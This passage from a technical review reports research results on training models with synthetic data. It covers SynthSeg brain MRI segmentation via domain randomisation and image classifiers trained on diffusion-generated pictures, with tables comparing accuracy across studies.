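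Training on real scans also worked much better here than in 2020. On the seven other collections, the earlier network had a median score of 0.60, while this one averaged 0.86. The newer network had 1,020 training scans instead of 20, and more data augmentation. Much of the earlier failure on T1-weighted scans therefore came from a small and uniform training set. SynthSeg's main advantage is on contrasts without labelled scans.

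Small differences in the table mean little. The reference labels for most test sets come from FreeSurfer, which itself scores only 0.85 to 0.88 against manual labels, so Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good. The CT result comes from only six scans. Billot and colleagues also used T2 and DBS scans of three other people from the same dataset to tune the randomisation ranges and choose the final network, so the tests on those two contrasts were not completely blind. They had no such validation scans for proton density, FLAIR or CT.

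Thick slices reduced SynthSeg's accuracy only moderately. When Billot and colleagues increased the slice spacing from 1 to 7 mm, SynthSeg lost an average of 3.8 Dice points (hundredths of the Dice score) and SAMSEG lost 7.6. They also measured the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. With FreeSurfer on high-quality T1-weighted scans, the two groups' average volumes differed by 1.38 standard deviations. On FLAIR scans with 5 mm spacing, where the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices, the difference was 1.24 with SynthSeg and 0.53 with SAMSEG.

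### Random against realistic brightness

In a 2020 test by Billot and colleagues, training with random brightness gave better results on average than imitating the target contrast. For the realistic version, they measured the brightness of each structure in seven real contrasts and drew the synthetic brightness from those measurements. This requires labelled target scans, which a developer would normally lack. The mean Dice score was 0.85 for random brightness and 0.82 for the realistic version. Random brightness did better on the T1 and T2 scans, while the two versions were about level on DBS and proton density.

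The 2021 experiments also included a separate network for each combination of contrast and resolution. These scored 2.6 points lower on average than the single general network. Narrowing the brightness ranges slightly made almost no difference, but limiting the means to 50–200 and the standard deviations to 1–15 lowered the score by 2.1 points.

Billot and colleagues suggest that wide ranges compensate for simplifications in the synthetic images. Brightness in real tissue does not vary as independent random noise around a single mean, so a synthetic image with the correct average brightness still differs from a real scan. A network trained only on such images can learn to depend on their artificial details. The experiments do not show that realism is harmful in general, since none of the synthetic scans had realistic texture.

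Variation in shape mattered more than the choice between random and realistic brightness. Removing the random deformations lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing the uneven scanner brightness lowered it by 3.7.

### What the label maps must cover

SynthSeg needs no target images and handles conditional shift in brightness well because its random draws already include most contrasts a scanner can produce. The draws vary anatomy only within limits, so the method does not cope well with brains unlike those in its label maps.

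A few training maps are enough for ordinary brains. Training on one gave scores between 0.68 and 0.80, and accuracy on most test sets stopped improving after five. Adding the 1,000 automatic maps helped mainly with older and diseased people. It raised the score by 4.7 points for the 30 people in the ageing study with the largest fluid-filled cavities relative to head size.

Errors in the automatic maps do little harm because the software generates each image from its map. If FreeSurfer outlined a hippocampus slightly too large, the hippocampus in the synthetic image is the same size, so the label is still correct for that image. With real scans, the same error would train the network to predict the wrong boundary.

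The maps must also include every tissue that appears in the scans, including those nobody wants to measure. In a test on hearts, the manual labels covered only seven regions, so Billot and colleagues divided the rest of each real scan into 3 to 10 groups of similar brightness and used these as extra labels. The resulting network averaged 0.84 on MRI and 0.88 on CT, although all its label maps came from MRI.

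### Poor hospital scans

Research scans are cleaner than most hospital scans. In *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI*, Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that SynthSeg "frequently falters" on scans with high noise, weak contrast or very low resolution. Its successor, SynthSeg+, uses several networks. One maps four broad tissue classes, another corrects implausible shapes in that map, and a third uses the corrected map and the scan to find individual structures.

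On 500 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, SynthSeg+ had a mean Dice score of 0.76. It scored 23.5 points higher than SynthSeg on the scans where SynthSeg had failed badly, and 2.4 points higher where SynthSeg had worked. On clean research scans at 1 mm, SynthSeg scored up to 1.4 points higher than SynthSeg+.

SynthSeg+ also predicts each region's Dice score from the segmentation alone and rejects results below 0.65. Its decisions agreed with an expert's pass or fail judgement on 98.1% of 594 scans. Only the segmentation networks were trained entirely on synthetic images. The correction and quality networks learned from segmentations of real scans that the researchers had artificially degraded, although the paper describes the method as trained only on synthetic data.

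### Infant brains

Infants are a hard test because both contrast and anatomy change. At birth, grey matter is brighter than white matter on T1-weighted scans, the reverse of the adult pattern. Random brightness should cover this reversal, but a newborn's brain also has only about a quarter of an adult's volume. SynthSeg's training shrinks each dimension by at most 20%, which still leaves 51% (0.8³) of the original volume.

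In *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance*, Dorfschmidt, Mak and colleagues (2026) ran SynthSeg+ on 26,716 scans of people from before full-term age to 35 years. None of the 1,493 scans from infants under three months passed the automatic quality check, and only 36% of scans from children under two did. Failures became more common as brain size fell outside the range of the training data.

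Their remedy requires no retraining. They change the voxel size recorded in the file so that the brain appears as large as an adult's, then crop the scan to within 25 mm of the brain. With these changes, 91% of the scans from children under two passed.

That increase overstates the gain in accuracy. On 57 infant scans with expert labels, rescaling raised the average Dice score of the worst region by about 5 points. Cropping did not improve that score further, but it considerably raised the predicted quality. Many scans had apparently failed because the quality network scored images with a lot of empty space inaccurately, not because the segmentation was bad. Dorfschmidt and colleagues also caution that an infant's brain differs from an adult's in proportions as well as size, because its parts grow at different rates.

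Training on infant anatomy is the more direct solution. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) reports that several recent methods for children use domain randomisation because there is little public data for this age group.

### Strokes, tumours and other lesions

The lesion labels in SynthSeg's training represent white matter damage common in older people. Leaving them out lowered the score by 3.9 points, mainly on the ageing study's T1-weighted and FLAIR scans. SynthSeg does not mark lesions as a separate class, and Billot and colleagues left a precise test on tumours and other pathologies to future work. *FastSurfer-LIT* notes that no public collection combines manual lesion outlines with manual whole-brain labels, which makes such a test difficult. The review *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) warns that networks may do poorly on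 rare lesions if the synthetic data include only healthy anatomy and common diseases.

Results from patients are mixed but not discouraging. *Deep Learning for Automated Ventricle and Periventricular Space Segmentation* reports that, in brain tumour patients, clinical ratings of SynthSeg's segmentations of the fluid-filled ventricles did not differ significantly from those of a network trained for the task. *Enabling new insights from old scans by repurposing clinical MRI archives* compares tools on scans from a multiple sclerosis trial. WMH-SynthSeg, an extension that also outlines white matter lesions, detected a 0.11% treatment effect on cortical volume in FLAIR scans. A newer tool, MindGlide, measured 0.14%, and SAMSEG detected no significant effect. The true effect is unknown, so the larger figure is not necessarily more accurate.

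*Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (Roberts, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) extended randomisation to lesions. Many earlier extensions took lesion shapes from real patients. The paper's method, PathoDraw, draws random lesions into healthy label maps, along nerve tracts, in areas supplied by blood vessels or anywhere in the brain, and sometimes pushes the surrounding tissue aside. It renders each brain with and without the lesion, and the network learns to predict the difference along with the healthy anatomy underneath.

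Lesion brightness is only partly random. PathoDraw mixes the brightness of the surrounding tissue with that of fluid or grey matter, so a lesion in bright white matter comes out dark, as real lesions often do in T1-weighted scans. The table gives Dice scores for finding real lesions. The last column shows the better of two published detectors. Both were trained on real healthy scans and need a separate model for each contrast.

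| Lesions and contrast | With random lesions | Without lesions in training | Best contrast-specific detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.369 | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| Glioma (a brain tumour), T1 | 0.537 | 0.228 | 0.437 |
| Glioma, T2 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.646 |
| Glioma, FLAIR | 0.622 | 0.494 | – |
| White matter lesions, T1 | 0.229 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| White matter lesions, FLAIR | 0.259 | 0.255 | – |
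| Swelling from PRES (a rare syndrome), FLAIR | 0.225 | 0.205 | – |

Random lesions helped greatly on T1-weighted scans but hardly at all for white matter lesions and PRES on FLAIR, perhaps because such lesions already stand out there. All the scores are upper limits, because the benchmark uses the true lesion outlines to choose the best detection threshold for each dataset. Even with these thresholds, the overlap for strokes and white matter lesions is low, partly because these lesions are small. Roberts and colleagues state that their method can detect only conditions that resemble the lesions it draws.

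### Current use

SynthSeg comes with FreeSurfer, and other software builds on it. *MICAFlow*, a processing pipeline for research and hospital scans, runs SynthSeg on each type of scan and uses the resulting label maps to align the scans. The same training approach has produced tools for removing the skull from scans, aligning scans of different brains and increasing resolution.

SynthSeg also has limits on very detailed scans. *GOUHFI* presents a similar tool for scanners with unusually strong magnets and compares it with SynthSeg on three brains scanned at 0.4 mm. SynthSeg, trained on 1 mm maps, missed fine detail in the cortex and consistently extended the outer layer of the cerebellum too far sideways. However, it identified that layer better than GOUHFI in one of the brains.

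Researchers who use SynthSeg on routine hospital scans supplement its quality score with other checks. The plan for a study of fluid build-up in patients at London memory clinics, *A protocol for a cohort study investigating clinical and radiological features*, includes a visual check of every segmentation, manual tracing of the ventricles in some patients and a comparison with another segmentation method.

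## Image classifiers trained on generated pictures

A text-to-image diffusion model can generate any number of training pictures from just the name of a class, such as "lorikeet" or "pirate ship", whereas SynthSeg needs label maps of brains and a robot simulator needs 3D models. The name also serves as the label, so nobody has to photograph or annotate anything. The generated pictures are the source domain, and real photographs are the target domain.

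### From a class name to labelled pictures

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, tried this with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available generator, and the classes of ImageNet. One of those classes is the papillon, a breed of small dog:

1. The simplest prompt is the class name, "papillon". But papillon is also the French word for butterfly, and Stable Diffusion produced butterflies. A classifier trained on them would learn to call a butterfly a dog.
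2. WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, lists the papillon under "toy spaniel" and gives a one-sentence definition of the breed. Adding either of these to the prompt produced dogs.
3. The dogs still looked much alike, mostly large and in the middle of the picture. Lowering a setting called the guidance scale from 7.5, the default, to 2 made them more varied.
4. The developer saves each picture with the label "papillon" and trains an ordinary classifier on the collection.

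Some studies filter the generated pictures before training. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, used CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a papillon" and kept the best-matching 30% of each class. This removes pictures in which the object is missing. It may not remove butterflies generated in place of papillon dogs, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the filter could make the same mistake. Filtering can also discard correct pictures that are difficult to classify. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated test images, reports that a CLIP filter removed more of these than the benchmark's own filter did.

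### Guidance, and the trade between fidelity and variety

At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u). It then combines the two estimates using the guidance scale w:

estimate = u + w (c − u)

Suppose u is 0.2 and c is 0.3 for one value in the image. The result is 0.3 with w = 1, 0.4 with w = 2, and 0.95 with w = 7.5. A high scale exaggerates whatever the prompt changes, so the pictures match the prompt more clearly but resemble each other more.

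Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They generated 1.3 million pictures at each setting, using only class names as prompts, and trained a classifier on each set. In the table, recognisability is the F1 score of an existing ImageNet classifier on the generated pictures, and variety is the spread of the pictures' features within a class.

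| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Variety | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 48.1% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 41.6% |
| 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 26.1% |

The settings that give the most recognisable pictures therefore produce the worst classifiers. Variety alone is not enough for an accurate classifier either. When a language model expanded each class name into 100 different sentences, variety rose to 0.85, but recognisability fell to 0.32 and accuracy was only 38.4%.

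The best prompts for Stable Diffusion were captions of real ImageNet photographs, which gave 55.0% accuracy at a guidance scale of 2. Writing such captions requires the real training set, and a developer who has that set has less need for generated pictures. Fan and colleagues found the best guidance scale for each generator by measuring accuracy on labelled real photographs. A developer without labelled photographs would have to use a value from studies like this one.

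### A synthetic copy of ImageNet

In their main experiments, Sariyildiz and colleagues made synthetic copies of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each with as many pictures per class as the original (about 127,000 in total). They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each copy and tested it on four kinds of real images: ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set, sketches, renditions such as paintings and toys (ImageNet-R), and photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong (ImageNet-A).

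| Training images | Guidance scale | Ordinary | Sketches | Renditions | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 87.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Class name | 7.5 | 43.1% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 8.8% |
| Class name | 2 | 63.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| Class name and definition | 2 | 64.8% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 14.0% |
| Class name and definition, 50 times as many | 2 | 73.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |

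On ordinary photographs, a classifier trained on generated pictures scored 14 points lower than one trained on real images, even with 50 times as many training images. But on sketches and renditions, the classifier trained on pictures generated from class names alone did slightly better than the one trained on photographs.

Adding definitions to the prompts barely changed accuracy on photographs but lowered it by 8 points on sketches and 13 on renditions. Bare class names sometimes produce drawings. "Pirate ship" tended to give illustrations, while adding the definition gave natural-looking pictures. Drawings are a flaw in training data when the test uses photographs, but they probably helped on sketches and renditions.

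The advantage disappeared with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A classifier trained on the synthetic copy scored 42.9% on ordinary photographs, 16.6% on sketches and 26.3% on renditions, while a standard ResNet-50 trained on the real images scored 76.1%, 24.1% and 36.2%. The number of classes may not be the only reason the advantage disappeared, because the prompts for this copy included definitions, and that version had done worst on drawings in the smaller experiment.

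The features were better than these accuracies suggest. Sariyildiz and colleagues froze the network trained on the 1,000-class copy and fitted a new final layer with real labelled images from ten other datasets. The network averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% and 66.5% for two networks trained on real ImageNet photographs.

### Fine-tuning the generator on the training set

A generator can also learn what each class name means from the real training images. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Imagen on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and generated a set of about the same size. A ResNet-50 trained only on the generated pictures reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for one trained on the real photographs with the same simple recipe. Pictures from BigGAN, an adversarial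 network, had given 42.7%.

Azizi and colleagues then added the generated pictures to the real ones. With a longer training recipe, this raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. Stronger classifiers gained less, and the best convolutional network they tried gained 0.3 points.

Adding more generated pictures did not help further. In a second test with high-resolution pictures, accuracy was 78.1% with equal numbers of real and generated pictures. It fell to 76.8% with three generated pictures for every real one, and to 73.7% with nine, which is worse than using no generated pictures. Azizi and colleagues suggest that a bias in the generator may have caused the drop. If the generator draws some classes slightly wrong and its pictures greatly outnumber the photographs, those errors affect training more than the correct examples do.

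This approach needs a full labelled training set, so it improves a classifier that a developer could already train. The main experiments tested classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether adding generated pictures helps in a new domain.

### Scaling up to 64 million pictures

Fan and colleagues asked how accuracy grows with the number of generated pictures. Up to about 4 million, the loss L on real test images followed a power law in the number of training images D:

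L ∝ D^(−k)

If k were 0.2, each doubling of the training set would multiply the loss by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. On ordinary photographs, k was smaller for generated pictures than for real ones, so classifiers trained on generated pictures start behind and fall further behind as both training sets grow. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to classes that the generators cannot draw correctly, since more pictures of a wrongly drawn object do not help.

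The next table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes. The ordinary photographs here come from ImageNet-V2, a later collection made to resemble the original test set.

| Training images | Millions | Ordinary | Sketches | Renditions | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.3 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 42.2% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 1 | 45.3% | 19.5% | 35.7% | 7.2% |
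| Stable Diffusion, captions | 64 | 55.0% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 1 | 40.4% | 33.5% | 52.9% | 5.1% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 64 | 49.6% | 44.7% | 69.3% | 11.5% |
| Imagen, captions | 8 | 58.7% | 27.3% | 51.0% | 16.4% |
| Muse, captions | 8 | 51.0% | 35.6% | 53.2% | 15.7% |

On sketches and renditions, a classifier trained on a million pictures generated with the 80 templates scored higher than one trained on all of ImageNet, but it scored 28 points lower on ordinary photographs. With 64 million generated pictures, the lead on renditions grew to 27 points. No classifier trained on generated pictures matched the one trained on real photographs when tested on difficult photographs.

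The templates probably explain much of this. OpenAI wrote them for CLIP, and they include phrases such as "a sketch of a", "a cartoon" and "a painting of a". The prompts therefore named the target domains, while ImageNet's training set consists mostly of photographs. Stable Diffusion could follow these prompts because its training images, collected from the web, include many drawings. The results show that a developer can use prompts in place of images from a target domain if the developer can name the domain and the generator can already produce images of it, but not that generated pictures make a classifier robust to changes nobody anticipated.

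Adding generated pictures to real ones also helped when real ones were scarce. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP networks on captioned pictures and tested them on 15 datasets. With 1 million captions, average accuracy was 9.9% with real pictures, 7.9% with generated ones and 16.5% with one real and one generated picture per caption. With 371 million captions, the averages were 65.7%, 48.8% and 66.1%, so adding generated pictures raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

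### Editing photographs into described conditions

A generator can alter a labeled photograph instead of creating a picture from scratch. One common technique adds noise to the photograph and then has a diffusion model remove it, guided by a description such as "a deer at night in the snow". The noise strength ranges from 0 to 1. Low values hardly change the photograph, while high values make the model redraw the deer as well as its surroundings.

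Dunlap and colleagues (2023) developed ALIA, a method that automates the descriptions used to edit training images. One model captions the images, and a language model condenses the captions into a short list of settings. An image editor then changes the setting of each photograph to others on the list, and a filter removes failed edits. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA improved classifiers that distinguish closely related classes more than existing augmentation methods did, even when the test images came from the same domain as the training images.

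An edit must change the setting without changing the evidence for the label. Geng and colleagues tested whether that evidence survives by passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion at different noise strengths, without trying to change the setting. For aircraft, strengths of 0.6 and above could damage the engines and wheels that distinguish one model, such as the Airbus A320, from another, and even the weakest edits lowered a classifier's accuracy. ImageNet's classes are broader, and an object such as a tabby cat stays recognisable after heavier editing, so accuracy did not fall much until the strength reached 0.5.

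The description also has to specify the right change. A developer who expects snow or darkness can include it in the description. ALIA takes its settings from the training images, so it can add a rare setting to images of every class but is unlikely to produce one that is absent from the data. Tissue slides are harder, because "darker purple" hardly specifies another hospital's stain, and a general-purpose generator was probably trained on few such slides.

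A developer who does not know the new setting can describe many possible settings to the image generator. Sariyildiz and colleagues generated each object in 365 kinds of scene from a standard list, whether or not the combination made sense. Some of the pictures lacked the object. At a guidance scale of 2, using these scenes raised accuracy on the difficult photographs from 14.9% to 21.9% and left accuracy on ordinary ones almost unchanged.

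### Retrieving real photographs instead

A generator's information about how an object looks comes entirely from its training images. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. If LAION contains 200 photographs of a rare aircraft, the generator can at best reproduce what those photographs show, and it may lose details such as the number of engines. The developer could instead search LAION for the 200 photographs and train the classifier on them directly.

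Geng and colleagues support this objection with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. Earlier studies had found that generated pictures chosen for a task could train better models than all of LAION. But those studies compared task-specific pictures with a general collection, so the advantage may have come from the selection rather than the generator. A fair comparison would use real images selected for the same task.

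Despite the theorem, a generator might present the same information in a form that is easier to learn from, so Geng and colleagues tested this. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real images from LAION-2B, either by searching the captions for class names or by using CLIP to find the images and captions closest to a class description. They removed copies of the test images, applied the same CLIP filter to both sets, and fine-tuned a CLIP network on each. The table shows the results for recognising 100 aircraft models, measured by fitting a final layer on real labelled photographs.

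| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

So about 33 generated pictures were worth one retrieved photograph. When CLIP matched each photograph to a class name without the final layer, its accuracy was 39.5% after training on the 15,000 retrieved images and 28.9% after training on the 500,000 generated ones. Geng and colleagues explain that the generated pictures look enough like aircraft to improve CLIP's features in general, but have too many wrong details for CLIP to learn the names of the aircraft models.

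Generated pictures helped most on the aircraft task. On the other four (ImageNet, textures, cars and flowers), retrieved images also matched or beat an equal number of generated ones. Generated pictures sometimes made the network less accurate than it was before training on them. Adding them to the full set of retrieved aircraft photographs also lowered accuracy, so they did not supply anything the photographs lacked.

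In the noise experiment, aircraft photographs edited at a strength of 0.5 contained heavy generator artefacts but kept the correct engines and composition. A classifier trained on them was still much better than one trained on pictures generated from text. Artefacts therefore explain only part of the deficit from text-generated pictures, and wrong content explains the rest.

One reply to the objection is that a developer cannot search a private collection, and when Geng and colleagues did their study, early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern text-to-image generators with public training data. Another is that a generator may combine familiar things in ways that no photograph in the collection shows, such as a particular bird in an unusual place. Geng and colleagues consider this the most promising use. They also cite a medical study in which generated images worked better than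 images retrieved from LAION. That study's generator was also trained on real medical images, though, so a strict comparison would allow retrieval from those images too.

These findings don't settle the question for a new domain, because Geng and colleagues compared only accuracy and left robustness to later work. The same objection applies to the success on sketches and renditions. Fan and colleagues compared generated drawings with ImageNet's photographs, but the web has many real drawings, and a developer could use "a sketch of a tench" as a search query instead of a prompt.

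### Newer generators, worse training data

Image generators have not become better sources of training data since these studies, although their pictures are far more realistic. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers on 500 generated pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes and testing them on real photographs. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though those generators scored higher on following prompts.

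Adamkiewicz and colleagues trace the decline partly to a loss of variety. They measured coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture close to them in feature space, and found that the newer models concentrate on a narrow range of attractive images. Texture degraded more than shape. The gap between real and generated training images was much smaller for classifiers that saw only depth maps, which contain no texture, than for those that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

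Detailed captions of real photographs improved the results, but producing them requires the photographs, as in the study by Fan and colleagues. The comparison also used a guidance scale of 2 for every model. Fan and colleagues had found that the best scale differs between generators, so some of the newer models might do better with a different scale.

In *Fast and Useful* (October 2026), Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues tried to fix the problem in distilled generators, which imitate a slower base model in a few steps. Their tests showed that strong guidance does most of its damage early in the process, so they trained a small add-on that is active only in the first step. It jumps from the initial noise to the half-finished image that the base model would have reached without extra guidance (w = 1). In FLUX.2-klein, this jump replaces the first three of the generator's four steps. The generator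 then finishes the picture as usual, without the add-on.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs after training on 1,281 generated pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

| Fast generator | As released | With the add-on | Slow base model without extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 8.4% | 34.2% | 37.2% |
| SD-Turbo | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.1% |

In a smaller test with 100 classes, FLUX.2-klein gave 43.2% with an add-on that imitated the base model without extra guidance, but only 20.1% with one that imitated it at a guidance scale of 4. For the released version of FLUX.2-klein, increasing the number of pictures per class from 100 to 1,281 made little difference, perhaps because the additional pictures resembled the earlier ones.

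The highest accuracy in the table comes from SD-Turbo's base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is years older than FLUX.2-klein. This agrees with the decline Adamkiewicz and colleagues report. A developer choosing a generator in late 2026 therefore has to train a classifier on its pictures and test it on real photographs, rather than judge the generator by how realistic its pictures look.

The main results of both 2026 studies concern ordinary photographs. The gains on sketches and renditions came from generators from 2022 and 2023, used with low guidance and, in the largest experiment, prompts for drawings. Newer models may follow such prompts more faithfully, but if they draw every sketch in the same style, a classifier trained on those sketches could still fail on sketches in other styles.
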